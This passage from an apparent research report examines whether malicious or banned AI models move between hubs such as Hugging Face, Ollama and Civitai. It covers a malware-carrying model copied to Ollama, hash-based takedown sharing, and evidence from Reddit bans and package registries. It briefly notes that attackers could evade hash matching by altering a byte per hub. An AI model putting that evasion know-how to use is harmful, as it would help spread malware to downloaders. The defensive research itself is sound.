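On 29 November, Cornelißen found one of timdedid's models in Ollama's registry, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen identified it without downloading it, because Ollama's manifest lists the hashes of the model's files. The SHA-256 hash of the model file matched one in Düzgün's report, so the file on Ollama was an exact copy of the malicious one.

The copy was under the account name timdedid, which suggests that the attacker put it there. With OpenCSG's bulk copying, by contrast, a hub may import a malicious model without the attacker's involvement. The attacker had probably published on both hubs before Hugging Face acted, since ThreatRoundup's summary of Düzgün's report includes the Ollama copy. If so, the copy is not a case of displacement, because the attacker already had a second place to distribute the file, and it remained available after the first one closed.

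The 173 downloads were about a third of the 482 that timdedid's three models had on Hugging Face two days earlier. The hubs may count downloads differently, and the Ollama upload date is not public, so the figures don't show which hub reached more people per day.

Ollama does not appear to have commented on the copy. ThreatRoundup listed it among the affected models on 2 December but did not report whether people could still download it. Removing the script from the hacked website would stop the attack even if the model stayed on Ollama, but nobody has reported whether the website's owner did so.

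### What Ollama documents about its registry

Strangers can publish on Ollama, as Cornelißen warns, so a model's presence there does not mean that Ollama has vetted it. Ollama's *Terms of Service*, last updated in March 2026, require users to be at least 18 and to give accurate information when signing up. Users may not break the law or "transmit harmful, offensive, or illegal content", and Ollama can suspend anyone who violates the terms. A model that tries to install malware would presumably count as harmful content, so Ollama has grounds to remove it.

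Ollama's terms do not mention scanning models for malware, though this is only weak evidence that Ollama doesn't scan. Under the terms, Ollama offers the service "as is", does not promise that it is secure, and limits its liability to what the user paid in the previous 12 months, or $100 for someone who paid nothing.

The terms list one address for complaints about copyright and trademarks and another for questions about the terms themselves, but they describe no procedure for reporting a malicious model.

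Ollama's record of handling reports about its own software is mixed at best. According to Borecraft, a small technical website, outside researchers and CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, disclosed flaws in April 2026 after waiting 90 days without a further response from Ollama. CERT/CC, an American body that coordinates such disclosures, published another flaw that month without any coordination with Ollama. Different people may handle reports about models in the registry, and they could respond faster.

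Ollama's users have one defence that doesn't depend on the registry, which is to supply their own chat template to replace the one in the file. Few people are likely to do this for every model, but a company could distribute checked templates to its staff.

### Shared hashes and takedown notices

Once Düzgün had published the hashes, Ollama could have found the copy by comparing them with the hashes in its manifests. A single entry would have covered all three of timdedid's repositories on Hugging Face and the copy on Ollama, because the files were identical. If Hugging Face had sent that entry to other hubs when it disabled the models, Ollama could have removed the copy by 28 November. The entry would not have helped people who downloaded the models before anyone recognised the attack.

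Hashes would have worked less well against Mir2k. Each of the two models had three versions of its template, so a complete list would have needed at least six hashes. An attacker who expected one could change a byte in the file for each hub. Hubs could make evasion harder by also sharing hashes of the templates alone. A template's hash would stay the same if attackers attached it to another model or compressed the weights differently, but not if they reworded it.

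Several services already do part of this job:

- VirusTotal lets other programs look up a file by its hash. Its interface for AI agents allows 1,000 lookups a day, so a large hub would need a bigger allowance. A lookup also helps only if somebody has submitted the file and an antivirus engine has flagged it, which makes it a poor guide to files that antivirus programs miss.
- abuse.ch runs MalwareBazaar, where people share malware samples, and ThreatFox, where they share signs of an infection, such as file hashes. abuse.ch's *Terms of Use* cover these and other general malware databases, which are not specific to AI models.
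- MITRE, an American non-profit, has a database of risks in public AI models. According to MITRE's *Terms of Service*, its risk overviews draw partly on vulnerability reports from users. They are for information only and do not oblige a hub to act.

Model hubs appear to have no channel for telling each other that they have removed a model and why. Instead, researchers and journalists contact each hub or publish what they find, as Düzgün and Cornelißen did.

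Hubs would need to check each other's notices before acting on them, because reports can be wrong. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a suspicious GGUF repository. Its author replied that the 44-byte file was a harmless demonstration of a flaw in llama.cpp's Python tools, and that the page explained this. The user apologised for not reading the explanation. If hubs automatically deleted files on another hub's notice, a mistake like that could remove legitimate research from all of them. It would be safer for the receiving hub to block downloads temporarily while a person checks the file.

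## How one could tell whether risk moves between hubs

Uploaders whose model is removed from one hub can often post it on another within minutes, because they still have the files, accounts are usually free, and hubs appear to have no channel for warning each other. If most uploaders do this, a strict hub protects its own users but displaces the harm to the hub with the least enforcement.

Malicious uploaders may not move to a hub with little enforcement, because they also want an audience and such a hub may not have much of one. After Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted accounts linked to the fake Qwen2 models, the attacker returned to Hugging Face despite its scanners.

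### Reach and survival

For someone spreading malware, the trade-off comes down to one product:

expected victims = reach × chance of staying online × chance of being run

Reach is the number of people who would download the model if nobody removed it. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Large, strict hub | Small, lax hub |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 10,000 | 500 |
| Chance of staying online | 10% | 90% |
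| Chance that a downloader runs it | 5% | 5% |
| Expected victims | 50 | 22.5 |

The attacker expects 50 victims on the strict hub, even though it removes nine out of ten malicious models, and 22.5 on the laxer one. Moving to the laxer hub would reach more people only if the strict hub cut a malicious model's chance of staying online below 4.5%. Even if every attack then moved, fewer people would be harmed than before.

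But an attacker can post on both hubs and expect 72.5 victims, 31% of them on the lax hub. If the strict hub then halves the upload's chance of staying online there to 5%, the total falls to 47.5 and the lax hub's share rises to 47%. A researcher who looked only at the shares might conclude that risk had moved, even though attackers hadn't changed where they post.

The example fits deepfake models less well. Volunteers copied Civitai's deleted models to Hugging Face, and people found the copies through a separate website. Uploaders who rely less on a hub to reach people lose less by moving, so displacement is more plausible.

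### Moving, posting everywhere and copying

A model that is no longer on one hub but is available on another may have got there in one of three ways. These look the same afterwards, but upload dates and accounts can distinguish them.

| Pattern | Who posts the second copy | When it appears | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | The same uploader | After the first hub restricts the model | Similar enforcement on both hubs |
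| Posting everywhere | The same uploader | Before any restriction | Shared removal notices |
| Copying | Another user, or the second hub itself | Before or after | Checks on imported models |

The closest thing to a study of displacement between model hubs is by Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*. They searched eight hubs for image generators whose pages openly advertised a use that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. About three-quarters were for sexual content.

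Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, shortly before its ban on models of real people. The next day, a batch of Civitai models appeared on CivArchive, a site that publishes no content policy. That batch made up almost half of the models in the study dated to April 2025, across all eight hubs.

Wang and colleagues' numbers fit copying better than migration, though the researchers call this a migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of hub. CivArchive indexes models from other hubs, and all 8,318 of its entries in the study were copies. Developers' uploads to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

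The copying kept banned models available on CivArchive, where 997 of the models, or 12%, were ones Civitai had removed. CivArchive relies mainly on Hugging Face to store archived files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, about 80% of which had a blank model card or none. A simple ranking of hubs by strictness would not have predicted that a site without a content policy would index files stored on the hub with the most file scanning.

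Some developers also posted their own models on more than one hub. The pages of 2,093 models linked to the same model on another hub. Other developers tried to prevent copying, including four who added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the cards of 12 models, partly so that a copy might trigger moderation on a stricter hub.

The study gives no sign that harmful image models are concentrated on ModelScope. It found 20 there and 621 on Hugging Face, 31 times as many, but Hugging Face has only somewhat under 20 times as many models overall. The researchers found candidates by keyword, though, so they would have missed models with innocent descriptions.

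### What happened after Reddit's bans

Researchers have studied displacement more thoroughly on Reddit. In 2015 Reddit banned several of its communities, called subreddits, for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and the racist r/CoonTown.

In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues compared members of two banned subreddits, r/fatpeoplehate (22,211 users) and r/CoonTown (3,347 users), with an equal number of users from subreddits that Reddit had not banned, matched by account age, number of posts and comment scores. They measured how much more the banned groups' language changed than the comparison groups' did. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of trends across the whole site.

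The gap in hateful language between each banned group and its comparison group shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on Reddit, twice the share in the comparison group. Those who stayed became more active in 1,201 other subreddits, but hateful language there did not rise significantly.

The ban therefore worked within Reddit. But Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a rival site with little moderation, and concluded that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem".

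*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many people moved from Reddit to Voat, using the rise in new Voat users after each ban and the usernames that appeared on both sites. The table compares r/fatpeoplehate with r/GreatAwakening, a subreddit for the QAnon conspiracy theory that Reddit banned in 2018.

| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate | r/GreatAwakening |
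|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit, did not join Voat | 65% | 30% |
| Used both sites | About 15% | Under 30% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit, did not join Voat | About 16% | Over 20% |

Most members of both communities never joined Voat. Of the r/fatpeoplehate members who did, almost four times as many used both sites as left Reddit. The researchers think the conspiracy theorists moved more often because their community mattered more to them.

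Users who moved from Reddit to Voat also had a smaller audience. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) compares six general-interest subreddits with their Voat counterparts and finds 158 times as much activity on Reddit.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. They fitted a trend line to the 120 days before each move and another to the 120 days after, then measured the jump between the lines. Daily posts fell by 55% for r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and by 73% for r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women or their own looks for their lack of a partner. However, the Trump supporters who moved became more hostile towards their usual targets.

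*Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) estimates that the ban on r/Braincels, another such men's forum, led some of its members to post in a subreddit for people leaving these movements, 46 more than expected.

A surge in activity on one site doesn't prove that users moved there from another. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts in the corresponding Voat communities for 90 days before and after each subreddit's ban. For r/fatpeoplehate, posts rose from 180 to 46,750, but without matching accounts across the two sites, Ahmed could not tell how many came from former Reddit users. For r/CringeAnarchy, activity on Voat began rising before the ban, so the ban alone can't explain the increase.

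### How far the Reddit evidence carries over

Uploaders who move between model hubs probably lose audience too, at least if they depend on a hub's own visitors. Organised groups can reduce this loss. Members of r/Incels planned their move on Discord, as did the people who copied Civitai's models.

A discussion community needs people to keep posting, so people see less hateful material when a forum loses half its posts. Losing half the copies of a deepfake model may change little, because users need only one working copy.

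Malware authors have no community to rebuild, and they change their account names. Matching usernames across hubs would miss most of them, so a study of model hubs would have to match files.

### Evidence from software packages

Software package registries are more like model hubs because people download and run files from them. The best known are npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and RubyGems for Ruby. Attackers often stay on the same registry. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) finds that they mostly release slightly changed versions of the same malware. One group published 15 malicious packages on npm in 11 days.

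Attackers also post on several registries, but this may be less common. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) reports that a check of ten days of uploads to npm and PyPI found 58 malicious packages. The researchers identified 12 campaigns that each used a single registry and one that used both.

Copies of malicious packages also outlast their removal from PyPI. According to *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023), more than 72% of reported malicious packages stayed on mirrors for an extended period after their discovery.

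None of these findings shows an attacker leaving a registry because it had become stricter. An attacker moving from npm to PyPI would also have to rewrite the malware in another language and target different programmers, whereas a model file works the same whichever hub it is downloaded from.

Add-ons for code editors are a closer match. Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and the independent Open VSX both distribute them, often for closely related editors. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced that Open VSX would scan add-ons at publication. That December, The Hacker News (2025) reported that malware called GlassWorm had returned in 24 add-ons across both marketplaces. The new scanning had not yet driven the attacker from Open VSX to Microsoft's marketplace.

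### Researchers find malware where they look

Most known malicious models were on Hugging Face, but most searches were done there too. The large malware searches by Zhao and colleagues, Casey and colleagues, and Düzgün covered only Hugging Face. A count of known attacks on each hub therefore has detection bias, meaning that it partly measures where researchers looked.

Package registries show how large the bias can be. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) applied one detection system to over a million packages from three registries. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) instead gathered 174 malicious packages used in real attacks. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) gives figures from the security company ReversingLabs, and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes a running total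 of its own finds.

| Source | npm | PyPI | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks* | 41 | 7 | 291 |
| *Backstabber's Knife Collection* | 109 | 28 | 37 |
| ReversingLabs, 2025 | About 9,000 | 891 | Not given |
| AWS, to May 2026 | 188,538 | 12 | Not given |

ReversingLabs found about ten malicious npm packages for each one on PyPI, while AWS found almost 16,000 for each one. Most of that gap must come from how the two companies search and count, because attackers' behavior can't account for a difference that large. The two older sources disagree about whether npm or RubyGems had more malware.

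Changes over time can mislead in the same way. ReversingLabs found 43% less malware on PyPI in 2025 but 73% more across all registries. These totals don't show whether any attackers switched from PyPI to npm. Part of the rise may have come from a single attack, Shai-hulud, which compromised more than 1,000 npm packages that year.

### Why finding nothing proves little

Searching the neglected hubs would reduce the bias, but attacks may be too rare for one search to reveal much. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models in 3,273,389 Hugging Face repositories, and Siddiq and colleagues counted 68,736 repositories on ModelScope in 2025. At Hugging Face's rate, the expected number on ModelScope is:

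5 ÷ 3,273,389 × 68,736 ≈ 0.1

A search would therefore probably find nothing even if the two hubs were equally risky. For rare, independent events, the chance of finding none is e^(−n), where n is the expected number of events and e is about 2.718.

| ModelScope's rate compared with Hugging Face's | Expected finds | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.10 | 90% |
| 10 times higher | 1.05 | 35% |
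| 29 times higher | 3.04 | 5% |

ModelScope has since grown to about 170,000 models, which would cut the 35% chance of finding none to about 7%. But malicious models aren't independent, because one attacker often uploads several. Two accounts published all five that Düzgün found. If the calculation counts accounts instead of models, a rate ten times higher would still leave a 66% chance of finding none among the 68,736 repositories. The calculation also assumes that GGUF files are equally common on both hubs.

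A search that covered more kinds of attack would be more informative. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among about 706,000 on Hugging Face, most of them in pickle files. At that rate, ModelScope's 68,736 repositories would contain about nine, and the chance of finding none would be roughly one in 7,000. That chance would be higher if malicious models occur in clusters, but finding none would still be real evidence that ModelScope had less malware of this kind.

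### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would combine a fair comparison between hubs with a record of what happened when one of them changed its rules:

1. Researchers run the same scanner, with the same settings, on every hub and check each alert by hand. They count attackers as well as models.
2. They record every file's hash, upload date, account and downloads. Separate hashes of the weights and the chat template would help them find copies that someone had slightly altered.
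3. They repeat this every week for several months before and after one hub changes a rule that the others leave alone. They keep the records of models that later disappear.
4. They compare the affected models with similar ones that the rule doesn't cover. For a ban on models of real people, these could be models of fictional characters.

Suppose a hub's ban cuts its uploads by 1,000 a month, and other hubs gain 300 more a month than their earlier trends predicted. Displacement would then be at most 30%. Matching hashes and accounts across hubs would show how many of the 300 were the same files from the same uploaders. Download counts would show whether those files still reached as many people.

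A study would need to choose its dates carefully. Civitai gave users notice before deleting models of real people, so a study that began on the day of deletion would have missed much of the copying. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left out the 15 days before and after each move to avoid a temporary burst of activity. On model hubs, that burst may be the most important period to study, since the mass copying to CivArchive came one day after Civitai's new rules.

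Researchers would also need the hubs' help. The large hubs hold too much data to download every week, and they publish different kinds of hash. Only the hubs have full records of what they removed and when. This study would be possible if hubs shared removal notices and hashes of models that break their rules, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

Movement between hubs would be harder to detect for malware than for deepfake models, because there are few malware cases and thousands of deepfake models. Researchers could still partly check whether deepfake models moved to Hugging Face after Civitai's 2025 ban. Wagner and Cetinic saved the hashes of Civitai's models before the ban, and researchers could use them to find copies on Hugging Face. The commit history there would show which surviving copies were uploaded before the ban and which after. Copies that Hugging Face has since deleted would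 be missing unless the company supplied its own records.
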